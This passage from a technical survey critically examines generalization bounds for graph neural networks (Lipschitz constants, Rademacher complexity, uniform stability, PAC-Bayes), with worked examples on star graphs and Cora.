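Tang and Liu prove that ‖Ã‖∞ is at most √(d_max/d_min). The same bound holds for every power of Ã, as shown in the section on node features, so on the star the norm is at most 1.581 at any depth.

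This also bounds APPNP's constant. APPNP's coefficients are positive and sum to 1, so ‖g(Ã)‖∞ can't exceed the same bound for any K. On the star with γ = 0.1, raising K from 2 to 10 increases the norm only from 1.305 to 1.329.

### How far the constants support a ranking

Tang and Liu use these constants to compare architectures, and offer SGC's smaller L as a reason why linear models often match nonlinear ones on test data. However, the difference between SGC and the GCN is a product of the proof. Step 2 of the derivation uses the largest row sum of Ã for every node. On the star, only the centre has row sum 1.465. The leaves have 0.816, and most of what the centre receives comes from the leaves. Adding up the actual row sums shows that the vector entering W₂ has length at most c_X·c_W·‖Ã²‖∞. The same correction works in step 4, so

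2 · c_X · c_W · ‖Ã²‖∞

is a valid constant for the GCN too, and equals L_SGC. In a star with 100 leaves, the correction lowers the GCN's factor from 49.6 to 4.1. With K layers, ‖Ã^K‖∞ replaces ‖Ã‖∞^K, and the exponential growth in this factor disappears. The factor c_W^(K−1) remains, so the constant can still grow exponentially if c_W exceeds 1.

The comparison also assumes that c_W is the same for all architectures, although training may produce weights of very different sizes. Even with the original constants, SGC loses its advantage over the GCN on the star if its c_W is more than 1.62 times the GCN's. Merging an SGC's two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, into a single matrix W leaves its predictions unchanged, but the constant becomes √2·c_X·‖Ã²‖∞, which does not contain c_W. L therefore depends on how the weights are written as well as on the function the network computes.

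For APPNP, Tang and Liu state without proof that a small γ makes ‖g(Ã)‖∞ smaller than ‖Ã‖∞. This holds on the star but not on every graph. If all nodes have the same degree, both norms are 1, and the GCN, SGC and APPNP all have the same L. The inequality reverses on a tree whose centre has 99 neighbours, each with seven leaves. There ‖Ã‖∞ is 3.31, while the APPNP filter with γ = 0.1 and K = 2 has norm 5.22, because two-step walks from the centre mostly end at leaves, which have much lower degrees than the centre's neighbours. APPNP's constant is still below the GCN's here, since L_GCN contains the square of 3.31, about 10.96. With K = 10 and a third level of branching, the filter's norm can exceed the square of ‖Ã‖∞ as well.

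Whether GPR-GNN's constant is lower or higher than the GCN's depends on the numerical values. With the coefficients in the table, it is lower if c_W is below about 0.64 and higher otherwise. This threshold also depends on how L_γ is derived. The derivation first gives the square root of the sum of the squared norms ‖Ã^k‖∞², and the last step replaces it with the larger sum of the norms. Without that step, GPR-GNN's value at c_W = 1 falls from 2.98 to 2.04, which is below the GCN's 2.146.

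All these constants describe the worst case over the allowed region of weights. The gradient in step 1 reaches length √2 only when the network puts all the probability on one wrong class. With two classes and a probability of 0.9 for the correct one, its length is 0.14, a tenth of the maximum. Near the end of successful training, the loss on most training nodes may therefore be much less sensitive to weight changes than L allows.

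### A rounded ReLU

For ordinary ReLU, L exists but P does not. The derivation of L only requires that the activation not increase lengths or differences. To see why P fails to exist, suppose an isolated node has the single feature 1 and a hidden unit multiplies it by a weight w. ReLU's slope jumps as w passes zero, which can make the gradient of the loss with respect to w jump by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small step, so no finite P is large enough.

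*Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* avoids the problem by requiring an activation whose slope is Lipschitz, such as the sigmoid, tanh or ELU. According to Tang and Liu, *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* also assumes a smooth activation. They weaken the assumption to a Hölder condition on the slope and replace ReLU with

σ(x) = 0 for x ≤ 0

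σ(x) = x^q for 0 < x ≤ s

σ(x) = x − (s − s^q) for x > s,

where 1 < q ≤ 2 and s = (1/q)^(1/(q−1)). The slope of x^q is q·x^(q−1), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to exactly 1 at x = s, so the pieces join without a corner. Because x^(q−1) is Hölder continuous with exponent q − 1, the activation is Hölder smooth with exponent α = q − 1. The power-q losses of Lei and Ying have the same exponent.

For q = 1.1, the switching point is s = 1.1⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.386. There the function equals s/1.1 ≈ 0.350, about 0.035 below ReLU. This is the largest gap between the two functions, and it stays constant for all larger x.

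| q | Exponent α | Switching point s | Offset from ReLU beyond s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.148 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.386 | 0.035 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.370 | 0.004 |

A closer match to ReLU therefore requires a smaller exponent, which gives a weaker guarantee. With q = 1.1, the slope is already 0.11 at x = 10⁻¹⁰, so it changes almost as abruptly as ReLU's. The constant also grows with width. It is q·d^((2−q)/2) for a vector of d hidden units, or about 7.1 when d = 64 and q = 1.1.

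### What P contains

In the two-layer GCN, the slope of the activation affects only the gradient with respect to W₁. If W₁ changes by Δ, the numbers entering the activation at any node change by at most c_X·‖Ã‖∞·‖Δ‖. Let P_σ be the activation's own Hölder constant. The slopes then change by at most P_σ times that amount raised to the power α. The other factors in the gradient are at most √2·c_W for the error passed back through W₂, c_X·‖Ã‖∞ for the aggregated features and ‖Ã‖∞ for the second aggregation. Together they give

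√2 · P_σ · c_W · c_X^(1+α) · ‖Ã‖∞^(2+α) · ‖Δ‖^α.

Tang and Liu use the square root of the number of classes instead of √2, so their term is larger when there are more than two classes.

The gradient also changes because the predicted probabilities and the node vectors change with the weights. These changes are at most proportional to ‖Δ‖, which is why the definition of P takes the maximum of ‖w − w′‖^α and ‖w − w′‖. The first term is larger when the distance is below 1. With α = 0.1, the bound on the gradient change is still 0.63·P for a step of length 0.01.

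Tang and Liu use results on stochastic gradient descent from *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization* (2021), which defines Hölder smoothness with the power α alone. The weights stay in a ball of radius r, so any two points are at most 2r apart, and ‖w − w′‖ is at most (2r)^(1−α)·‖w − w′‖^α. Converting between the definitions therefore multiplies P by up to (2r)^(1−α), which is about 15 for r = 10 and α = 0.1.

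Unequal degrees can affect P more than L. Some of the terms proportional to ‖Δ‖ contain ‖Ã‖∞⁴, because the change in the probabilities and the node vector that multiplies it each contribute a factor of ‖Ã‖∞². On the star ‖Ã‖∞⁴ is 4.61, but, as before, adding up the actual row sums gives a smaller value, 1.76. In APPNP the corresponding factor is ‖g(Ã)‖∞², or 1.70 with the coefficients above. APPNP has an activation after each of its two weight matrices, so changing either matrix can alter the activation slopes that appear in both gradients. SGC has no activation, so its bound has no term with the power α. Its gradient is Lipschitz in the weights, and for short steps the bound shrinks in proportion to the step.

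## From weight constants to a generalization bound for stochastic gradient descent

Tang and Liu use the constants L and P to bound the generalization gap of a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which picks one labelled node at random in each step and moves the weights to reduce the loss on it. For m labelled and u unlabelled nodes, the main term of the bound is

44.5 · (m+u)^1.5/(mu) · √d · L · R,

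where d is the number of weights and R limits how far training can move them from their initial values. The proof bounds the gap for all weights within that distance at once.

### Transductive Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. A class that matches noise well can also fit the labelled nodes without predicting the others. In the transductive version of El-Yaniv and Pechyony, each node i gets a random sign σ_i, which is +1 with probability p, −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p = mu/(m+u)². If a vector v lists one network's losses on all m+u nodes, the complexity of the class is

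(1/m + 1/u) · E[ largest value of σ₁v₁ + … + σ_(m+u)v_(m+u) over all v in the class ].

A class with a single network has complexity 0 because the random signs cancel on average. If a class can instead produce every pattern of zeros and ones as losses, the best pattern has a 1 exactly where the sign is +1. This happens at p(m+u) nodes on average, so the complexity is 1.

El-Yaniv and Pechyony prove that for losses between 0 and 1, with high probability over the choice of labelled nodes, every network in the class satisfies

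R_u ≤ R_m + complexity + two slack terms.

The slack terms depend only on m, u and the required probability. On Cora with 30% of the nodes labelled (m = 812, u = 1,896), they total about 0.30 at 95% probability. The class can depend on the features of all nodes, including the unlabelled ones, as message passing requires.

Oono and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization Analysis of Transduction through Gradient Boosting*, apply this complexity to GNNs. They build the network by boosting, which adds one component per round, and their bound sums the complexities of the rounds. Tang and Liu adapt the approach to SGD. They take the class of all networks whose weights are within R of their initial values, and replace p by 1/2, which can only increase the complexity. For the class that contains every pattern of zeros and ones, this replacement raises the complexity on Cora from 1 to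 2.38.

Cross-entropy can exceed 1, so the slack terms should also contain a factor for the range of the loss. Tang and Liu include this factor in a companion theorem about gradients but omit it here. The omission hardly matters because the complexity term is far larger.

### From a cover of the weights to a bound on the complexity

The class contains infinitely many networks, so the proof approximates them with finite covers. It measures the distance between two networks by the root mean square difference of their losses over all nodes. A single fine cover would need too many balls to give a good bound. Dudley's integral, a standard technique, uses a sequence of covers instead:

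1. Begin with one ball around the initial network that contains the whole class, and halve the radius at each stage. Every network then has a nearby centre in each cover.
2. Write a network's losses as the initial losses plus the jumps from each centre to the next. The initial losses contribute nothing, because they form a single fixed vector.
3. Each stage has finitely many possible jumps. By Massart's lemma, the expected largest signed sum over K vectors of length at most s is at most s·√(2·log K).
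4. Add up the stages. Coarse stages have long jumps but few centres, while fine stages have many centres but short jumps.

If N(r) is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the losses, the result is

complexity ≤ 12 · (m+u)^1.5/(mu) · ∫ √(log N(r)) dr, with r from 0 to LR.

L enters here because, as in the background section, weight balls of radius r/L cover the losses to within r. A ball of radius R in d dimensions needs at most (3R/ρ)^d balls of radius ρ, so

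log N(r) ≤ d · log(3LR/r).

For 23,040 weights and ρ = R/2, this allows about 10^17,900 balls. The integral contains only the square root of that number's logarithm, which is about 203.

Tang and Liu bound the integral by 3.71·√d·LR, and multiplying by 12 gives the constant 44.5. The exact value of the integral is about 1.42·√d·LR, which would lower the constant to 17.

### How far training can move the weights

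SGD changes the weights in step t by

w ← w − η_t · ∇ℓ(w; z), with learning rate η_t = 1/(t + t₀).

To bound R, Tang and Liu take a result from *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization*. It requires the gradients to have bounded variance and their length times √η_t to stay below a constant. It also requires t₀ ≥ (2P)^(1/α), where P is the Hölder smoothness constant in the weights and α its exponent. The theorem then states that after T steps, the gap R_u − R_m is with high probability at most of order

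L · (m+u)^1.5/(mu)

times a factor that depends on T and α.

| Exponent α | Factor | T = 300 | T = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (rounded ReLU with q = 1.1) | √(log T) · T^0.4 | 23.4 | 69.6 |
| 0.5 | log T | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Above 0.5 | √(log T) | 2.4 | 2.8 |

L scales the whole bound, while α controls how fast the bound on R grows with the number of steps T. When α is below 1/2, the growth factor includes T^(1/2−α), which is about 9.8 for α = 0.1 and T = 300. When α is above 1/2, only the slowly growing √(log T) remains. SGC has α = 1 because it has no activation function, so this part of the bound favours it over a GCN with the rounded ReLU even if both have the same L.

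The condition on t₀ severely limits the theorem for small α. With α = 0.1, t₀ must be at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for P = 1 and at least 10¹⁰ for P = 5. In the second case, the learning rate starts at 10⁻¹⁰, so 300 steps hardly change the network. With α = 1 and P = 5, t₀ = 10 is enough. The formula in the previous section gives an even larger P, at least 10, for a GCN with 64 hidden units and c_X = c_W = 1.

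A more direct argument also avoids the power of T. A differentiable loss with Lipschitz constant L has gradients of length at most L. As long as the weights stay in the region where L applies, T steps can move them by at most

L · (η₁ + … + η_T) ≤ L · log(1 + T/t₀).

This grows only logarithmically for every α. With t₀ = 1 and T = 300, the logarithm is 5.7, compared with a factor of 23.4 in the theorem. The disadvantage is that R now contains L, so the bound on the gap is proportional to L² instead of L.

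### Early stopping

Since their bound grows with T, Tang and Liu see it as support for early stopping, which means ending training when the error on held-out data stops improving. In their experiments, the GCN's loss gap increased during training on all three datasets. But the theorem gives no usable estimate of when to stop, because an upper bound can grow while the gap stays the same, and the direct argument shows that a small α does not require the factor T^0.4.

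Stopping too early also leaves the training error high. Tang and Liu analyse this trade-off under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the training error is well above its minimum. The test error then exceeds the lowest possible training error by at most the bound on the gap plus an optimization term. After T steps, this term is of order T^(−α) for α below 1, so with α = 0.1, halving it takes 1,024 times as many steps. In practice networks train much faster than that, so this estimate is also very pessimistic.

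The trade-off disappears under stronger assumptions. A later version of *Improved Learning Rates for Stochastic Optimization* proves that if both the training error and the expected error satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the bounds on the optimization error and on the gap between their gradients both decrease with more steps. The theorem assumes independent examples and smooth losses, and requires the number of examples to exceed a certain multiple of the number of weights. Cora has 812 labelled nodes in Tang and Liu's experiments, while even a small GCN for it has tens of thousands of weights.

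### The size of the bound on Cora

With 30% of Cora's 2,708 nodes labelled, the sample factor is

2,708^1.5 / (812 × 1,896) ≈ 0.0915.

Assume that a two-layer GCN has 16 hidden units. With 1,433 features and 7 classes, it has 1,433 × 16 + 16 × 7 = 23,040 weights, and √d is about 152. The complexity term is then

44.5 × 0.0915 × 152 × L · R ≈ 618 · L · R.

Evaluating the integral exactly would lower this to about 236·L·R. Tang and Liu's networks had 64 hidden units and therefore 92,160 weights, which doubles the term to about 1,236·L·R.

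L and R cannot be small enough to keep the bound from being vacuous. Tang and Liu assume a radius of at least 1, and a ball of that size contains weight matrices with spectral norm at least 1, so c_W is at least 1. The infinity norm of Ã is also at least 1. If the longest feature vector has length 1, L is therefore at least 2, and the complexity term is at least 1,236 even with 16 hidden units. That is far larger than the loss from guessing all seven classes with equal probability, which is 1.95, and the loss gap that Tang and Liu measured for the GCN on Cora, which was 0.30.

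More data would tighten the bound slowly, because the sample factor shrinks in proportion to 1/√(m+u) when the share of labelled nodes is fixed. With L = 2, R = 1 and the same 23,040 weights, the graph would need about four billion nodes to bring the complexity term down to 1.

A vacuous bound can still rank architectures correctly if it is too large by roughly the same factor for each of them. If two architectures have the same number of weights and the same R on the same dataset, the ratio of their bounds is the ratio of their L's. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the bounds are equally loose. In the previous section's example they are not, because a more careful derivation lowers the GCN's constant to that of SGC. The number of weights can also differ. If SGC's two weight matrices are merged into one, it has 10,031 weights on Cora, so √d is about a third of the value for a GCN with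 64 hidden units.

### Tang and Liu's experiments

Tang and Liu compared the architectures on three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. In each of 10 runs, they trained on a random 30% of the nodes for 300 iterations and tested on the rest. They removed dropout, which switches off random units during training, and used batches of 512 nodes. They used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, so the theorem for plain SGD does not strictly apply.

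The table shows the average accuracy gap in percentage points and the average test accuracy in percent.

| Architecture | Cora gap | Cora test | Citeseer gap | Citeseer test | Pubmed gap | Pubmed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 9.76 | 85.91 | 22.11 | 71.78 | 1.08 | 85.29 |
| SGC | 5.33 | 82.39 | 11.50 | 74.37 | 0.73 | 82.00 |
| APPNP | 7.72 | 79.14 | 9.99 | 74.12 | 0.85 | 82.86 |
| GPR-GNN | 8.90 | 87.24 | 19.08 | 73.79 | 0.96 | 85.07 |
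| GAT | 11.00 | 86.10 | 22.69 | 72.90 | 1.52 | 85.45 |
| GCNII | 7.69 | 82.85 | 14.85 | 73.61 | 0.88 | 84.70 |
| GCN, six layers | 13.45 | 82.49 | 26.48 | 66.74 | 1.49 | 84.21 |
| GCNII, six layers | 6.24 | 82.85 | 13.49 | 72.89 | 0.80 | 83.67 |

SGC and APPNP have smaller gaps than the GCN on all three datasets, and GPR-GNN has a larger gap than APPNP. Tang and Liu see this as agreeing with their formulas for L, but they did not compute L for any of these networks, which would have required the norms of the trained weights and of Ã for each dataset. The experiments therefore test only the predicted order of the gaps, which other differences between the architectures could also produce.

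One of these is how well the networks fit the training data. Adding the gap to the test accuracy on Cora gives a training accuracy of about 96% for the GCN and GPR-GNN, but 88% for SGC and 87% for APPNP. A model that fits its training data less closely tends to have a smaller gap, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

A smaller gap often came with lower test accuracy. Among the architectures in their standard form, GAT, the GCN and GPR-GNN had the three largest gaps and the three highest test accuracies on both Cora and Pubmed. On Citeseer the pattern was nearly reversed, and SGC had the highest test accuracy.

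Comparing depths is more informative because it varies depth within a single architecture. Going from two to six layers increased the GCN's loss gap from 0.30 to 0.91 on Cora and from 0.77 to 2.12 on Citeseer, and lowered its test accuracy. GCNII's loss gap fell from 0.19 to 0.16 on Cora and stayed at 0.43 on Citeseer. The direction of the GCN's change agrees with the formula for L. On a graph with equal degrees and c_W = 1, L grows by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7 from two to six layers, and larger weights or unequal degrees can make it grow faster. Checking whether L grew as much as the gap did would require measured weights, which are not available.

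### Weight norms instead of the number of weights

Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2021), in *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, bound the same complexity without counting weights. They follow random signs through the layers and limit each weight matrix by its infinity norm, at most ω. For K layers without bias terms, an activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and f features per node, their bound on the complexity is

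ω · √(2/f) · (2ω)^K · ‖Ã‖∞^K · ‖ÃX‖ · √(log(m+u)),

where ‖ÃX‖ is the length of the longest column of ÃX. Bias terms add an amount proportional to (m+u)²/(mu), which is 4.76 when 30% of the nodes have labels, however large the graph is.

For example, with two layers, ω = 1, and a graph of Cora's size in which all nodes have the same degree, the bound is 0.42·‖ÃX‖. If the features are zeros and ones and no word occurs in more than 900 documents, the longest column has length at most 30 and the bound is at most 12.6. This is still vacuous, but much smaller than 1,236.

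Tang and Liu object that the bound does not shrink as the graph grows. In the example, 100 times as many documents with the same word frequencies would make it more than 12 times larger, while their own bound would become 10 times smaller. They therefore call their bound "much sharper". But their order notation omits √d, which on Cora is larger than √(m+u), so the claim holds only for graphs that are very large relative to the neural network.

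Esser and colleagues acknowledge that their bound lies outside the range from 0 to 1, and compare only its trends with measurements. They used Cora and random two-community graphs with 500 nodes, 100 of them labelled. As the bound predicts, the measured generalization gap fell with more labelled nodes and was smaller in networks with residual connections to the original features, like those in GCNII. The bound also predicts exponential growth with depth, but the measured gap grew quickly over the first three layers and then more slowly.

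*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* tests the ranking more strictly. On each of nine datasets, it varies the number of message-passing layers from 1 to 32 and the final classifier from one to four layers, then compares the order of the bounds with the order of the measured gaps. On Cora, the rank correlation for the bound of Esser and colleagues is −0.92 for SGC and 0.29 for the GCN. For SGC, the correlation is negative on all nine datasets, so networks with larger bounds tended to have smaller gaps. The test does not include Tang and Liu's bound, but it shows that a vacuous bound that matches a few trends may still rank networks unreliably.

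### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Tang and Liu list bounds without the number of weights as a task for future work. The optimal transport paper, by Park and colleagues, offers one that depends on the node vectors after message passing. For each class c, it measures two quantities:

- the transport distance between the vectors of the class's training and test nodes, averaged over new random splits
- the steepness M_c, the largest change in the classifier's margin per unit of distance between two node vectors.

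The margin is the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class. The bound multiplies the two quantities for each class, sums the products weighted by class size, and divides by a chosen margin γ. Two small terms account for the random split. M_c is a Lipschitz constant in the node vectors, measured only on the nodes that exist, and is unrelated to L.

The theorem is stated for all encoders (message-passing parts) at once, which cannot be true if the encoder can memorize the split. Suppose that two equally large classes share a graph of Cora's size. An encoder places the training nodes of class 1 at position 1 on a line and its test nodes at −1, and does the opposite for class 2. If the classifier's margin is the position for class 1 and the negative of the position for class 2, it is right on every training node and wrong on every test node, so the gap is 1. But new random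 splits mix the two positions in nearly equal proportions, so the transport distances are small and, with γ = 0.5, the bound is only about 0.17. The guarantee therefore requires either some limit on the encoder's flexibility or an encoder chosen independently of the split, and a trained GNN's encoder is not independent of it.

The quantity works much better as a measurement. In the same test, an estimate that uses only training labels correlates positively with the gap in 44 of 45 combinations of dataset and architecture. On Cora, the rank correlation is 0.79 for SGC and 0.55 for the GCN. The quantity may also explain why the gap can first rise and then fall with depth. Repeated aggregation brings nodes of the same class together, which shortens the transport distances, but it also brings different classes together, so the classifier has to be steeper to separate them.

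Two other recent papers focus on the graph. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) keeps transductive Rademacher complexity but bounds it separately for different aggregation mechanisms, which makes the effect of the edges explicit. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) covers the space of inputs instead of the space of weights. Its bound for nodes does not depend on the size of the graph, but it can become arbitrarily large unless the degrees are bounded.

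## Bounds from stable training and from noise in the weights

The bound in the previous section covers every network that training could in principle produce, including many that it never would in practice. Two other kinds of bound focus on the trained network. Stability bounds depend on how much a single training example can change it, and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how much random noise its weights can tolerate. Deriving either bound requires knowing how the network responds to changes in its weights.

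### Uniform stability

A training algorithm is β-uniformly stable if removing any one example from any training set changes the expected loss on any example by at most β. The expectation is over the random order in which SGD picks examples. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the expected loss by at most 2β.

A small β implies a small generalization gap. A training example differs from a fresh one only because the network has trained on it. Swapping it for a fresh example and retraining changes its expected loss by at most 2β, so the expected gap is at most 2β too. *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Verma and Zhang (2019), uses a version that holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples:

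gap ≤ 2β + (4mβ + M) · √(log(1/δ)/(2m)),

where M is the largest possible loss. The gap vanishes with more data only if β shrinks faster than 1/√m. Ideally β is proportional to 1/m.

### Two runs of SGD on a one-layer network

Verma and Zhang bound β for a single-layer GCN, following a method that Hardt, Recht and Singer introduced in 2015. With one feature per node and a single weight θ, the network's output at a node is σ(aθ), where a is the node's aggregated feature. Let g be the largest |a| at any node and η the learning rate, and suppose the loss and the activation both have Lipschitz constant 1.

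Suppose we train the network twice, with the same initial weight and the same order of nodes, but replace one training node in the second run. Let Δ be the distance between the two resulting weights.

1. The runs agree until SGD picks the replaced node, which has probability 1/m in each step. Both gradients then have length at most g, so the step adds at most 2ηg to Δ.
2. On any other node, the gradients differ only because the weights do. If the loss and the activation have Lipschitz slopes, the gradients differ by at most νg²Δ for some constant ν. The step therefore multiplies Δ by at most 1 + ηνg².
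3. After T steps, the losses of the two networks on any node differ by at most gΔ.

Adding up the steps gives

β ≤ ((1 + ηνg²)^T − 1) / (νm).

The second step excludes ReLU because of the jump in its slope, so the proof needs a smoother activation such as ELU.

Verma and Zhang set ν to the product of the smoothness constants of the loss and the activation, which is too small in general. With squared error and no activation function, the product is zero, but the gradients of the two runs differ. The sum of the two constants is a valid choice here, and Yang and colleagues' later analysis of deep networks has this form.

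### The eigenvalue bound

Verma and Zhang replace g with λ, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the filter, their name for the matrix that aggregates the features. If the filter is asymmetric, λ is its largest singular value instead. They state that β is of order λ^(2T)/m. For T = 100, λ^(2T) is about 10³⁵ when λ = 1.5 and 1 when λ = 1.

This contrast exaggerates the benefit of normalization, because the order notation omits the 1 and the learning rate from the factor 1 + ηνλ². The table shows mβ computed from the full formula for ν = 1 and T = 100.

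| Learning rate | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 10³⁰ | 10⁵¹ |

The bound grows exponentially with T even when λ = 1. With 812 labelled nodes and a learning rate of 0.01, 100 epochs (passes through the training data) take 81,200 steps, which makes mβ about 10³⁵¹.

The formula depends on the filter and the learning rate only through the product ηλ². In training, doubling every entry of the filter has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate and doubling the initial weight. Comparing filters at a fixed learning rate therefore partly compares the effects of different learning rates.

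The exponential growth comes from the second step of the proof, which allows the runs to move apart on every node. For convex smooth losses, a gradient step with a small enough learning rate never increases the distance between two weight vectors. The bound on the expected gap is then

2G² · ηT/m,

where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the weights. Lei and Ying use this result of Hardt and colleagues as their point of comparison. It applies to SGC with its two weight matrices merged into one, since training it is ordinary logistic regression on aggregated features. If all nodes have the same degree and feature vectors of length 1, G is √2, so each epoch at a learning rate of 0.01 adds 0.04 to the bound. After ten epochs it is 0.4, well below the 1.95 that guessing among seven classes would cost. The exponential formula exceeds 10³⁰ at that point. However, both results treat the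 labelled nodes as independent samples.

### Which norm the proof needs

Replacing g by λ is valid if the features in a node's neighbourhood together form a vector of length 1. In their experiments, Verma and Zhang instead scale each node's feature vector to length 1. The aggregated vector can then be as long as the filter's largest row sum, its infinity norm. λ and the infinity norm rank the filters differently, for example on the star graph. Here D is the diagonal matrix of degrees without self-loops.

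| Filter | Largest singular value, 4 leaves | Largest singular value, 100 leaves | Infinity norm, 4 leaves | Infinity norm, 100 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + I | 3 | 11 | 5 | 101 |
| D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2) + I | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| D⁻¹A + I (random walk) | 2.5 | 10.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ã | 1 | 1 | 1.465 | 7.05 |

Verma and Zhang conclude that the symmetric and random-walk filters are uniformly stable because their eigenvalues do not grow with the graph. For the random-walk filter, however, their definition uses the largest singular value, which grows with the size of a star graph. Their conclusion still holds for this filter in a one-layer network if each node's feature vector has length 1, because the filter's infinity norm is always 2. With the same features, the conclusion fails for the symmetric filter on large stars.

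Their experiments on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed used ELU activations and trained for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 1 and one node per step. The gap between training and test loss was much larger for A + I than for the normalized filters on all three datasets. They also tested stability directly by altering one training node and repeating the run with the same random seed. The weights of the two runs moved far apart with A + I, while the distance between them soon settled at a fixed value with the normalized filters.

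These results match the predicted order but not the predicted growth, since the gap stopped changing after some number of iterations while the bound keeps growing exponentially. Verma and Zhang acknowledge that their bounds are pessimistic. The experiments also used the same learning rate for all filters, so they don't show whether A + I would remain less stable with a suitably smaller one.

### Deeper networks

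Zhou and Wang extended the stability approach to networks with several layers in 2021. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, the resulting bounds depend on the filter and on its product with the node features, and the error tends to grow with depth.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights into Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, give an explicit bound for K hidden layers and an output layer. Two complications arise that a single layer avoids. Backpropagation sends the error through several weight matrices, and the vectors entering the later layers differ between the two runs because the earlier weights do. The resulting bound on the gap is of order

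C_g^(2T(K+1)) / √m,

where C_g is the spectral norm of the filter. For K = 0, this agrees with the one-layer result.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks like 1/√m whenever C_g does not depend on the size of the graph. But their full formula contains the Frobenius norm of the entire feature matrix. If each of N nodes has a feature vector of length 1, the square of this norm is N. On Cora, with one hidden layer, a learning rate of 0.01 and all other constants equal to 1, the bound allows the two runs to move apart by a factor of 137 in a single step. This factor grows with the graph, so with a fixed share of labelled nodes the bound grows instead of shrinking.

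They measured the gap in loss for five-layer GCNs after 200 iterations, with 32 hidden units per layer.

| Dataset | Gap with Ã (C_g = 1) | Gap with D⁻¹A + I | C_g of D⁻¹A + I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.352 | 1.796 | 4.746 |
| Citeseer | 2.661 | 3.061 | 4.690 |
| Pubmed | 1.571 | 2.497 | 7.131 |

The filter with the larger norm has the larger gap on every dataset, but only by 15% to 59%, whereas the order term would make the gap larger by a factor of more than 10^1,300. The last column also contradicts their statement that the norm of the random-walk filter does not depend on the graph's size. The norm can reach 4.7 or more because it grows at nodes with many low-degree neighbours, as on the star. They trained with Adam, so the theorem for SGD does not strictly cover these networks.

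The gap also grew as they increased the number of layers from one to five and when they doubled the width to 64. For Ã, the order term equals 1 at any depth, so it cannot explain the effect of depth. The full formula can, because it also contains powers of the largest spectral norm of the weights and a factor that grows polynomially with K. They attribute the effect of width to the larger spectral norm that a wider matrix can have when its entries are bounded. Doubling the width doubles the largest possible norm. But for random entries of fixed size, the norm only grows by a factor of about √2, and common initialization schemes shrink the entries to offset that.

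They also sketch extensions to GCNII and to graph transformers, which use attention. The sketch for transformers bounds the change in the gradient by a constant times the change in the weights, but this bound cannot hold at the kink of the layer's ReLU.

*On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* uses a transductive form of stability, which compares training runs before and after a training node and a test node swap places, so it does not require the nodes to be independent. Yang and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that deeper models are more stable, but the paper argues that deep GCNs can fit the training data very well and that the training strategies needed for this make them generalize worse. It proposes separating the weight matrices from the aggregation, as APPNP does.

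### Stability with Hölder continuous gradients

Lei and Ying weaken the conditions on the loss. They measure stability by how far the trained weights move when one training example is replaced, averaged over the choice of example. For smooth convex losses, their bound depends on the training losses at each step instead of the largest possible gradient. It therefore covers squared error with unbounded weights, and steps taken when the training loss is already low add little to it.

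They then require only that the gradient be Hölder continuous with an exponent α below 1. The loss must still be convex. A gradient step can now push two runs apart, as the absolute value |w| shows (α = 0). Suppose that one run is at w = 0.001 and the other at −0.001, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one step they are at −0.099 and 0.099, so their distance has grown from 0.002 to 0.198, almost twice the learning rate. In general, this effect adds a term of order

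η₁^(2/(1−α)) + … + η_T^(2/(1−α))

to the bound on the average squared distance. The term does not contain the number of examples n, so more data alone cannot reduce it. Smaller steps can, but then training needs more of them.

For α of at least 1/2, about n steps suffice to bring the expected error within order 1/√n of the best possible, the same number as for smooth losses. Smaller α requires on the order of n^((2−α)/(1+α)) steps. With n = 812 and ignoring constants, that means 812 steps for α = 1/2, about 106,000 for α = 0.1, and 659,000 for α = 0. The final guarantee is the same in all three cases. Lei and Ying's stability bound thus covers losses with corners, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines, but these losses require longer training.

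Verma and Zhang assume Lipschitz slopes, as do Yang and colleagues. Tang and Liu use their Hölder exponent only to bound how far SGD moves the weights. None of these analyses applies Lei and Ying's argument to a GNN. Their argument would cover the merged SGC with a hinge loss, except for the dependence between nodes, because that problem is convex. The loss of a GCN with a hidden layer is not convex in the weights.

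Without convexity, a Hölder condition does little to limit how far apart two runs of SGD can move. The distance Δ between them can grow by ηPΔ^α in each step, where η is the learning rate and P is the Hölder constant. Suppose P = 1 and the runs start 10⁻¹⁰ apart, then continue for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. With α = 1, the bound on their final distance is 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With α = 1/2, it is about 0.23, and a smaller initial distance would hardly lower it. A large training set, in which each example has only a small influence, therefore hardly improves the bound. Using the rounded ReLU in a GCN does not solve this problem.

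### PAC-Bayes and the perturbation lemma

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a random choice of network. One fixes a distribution over weights before seeing the data, the prior, and compares it with a second distribution, the posterior, which may depend on the data. For N independent training graphs and an error between 0 and 1, Vasileiou and colleagues give the basic result, due to McAllester. With probability 1 − δ, the average test error under the posterior exceeds the average training error by at most

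√((KL + log(2N/δ)) / (2(N−1))).

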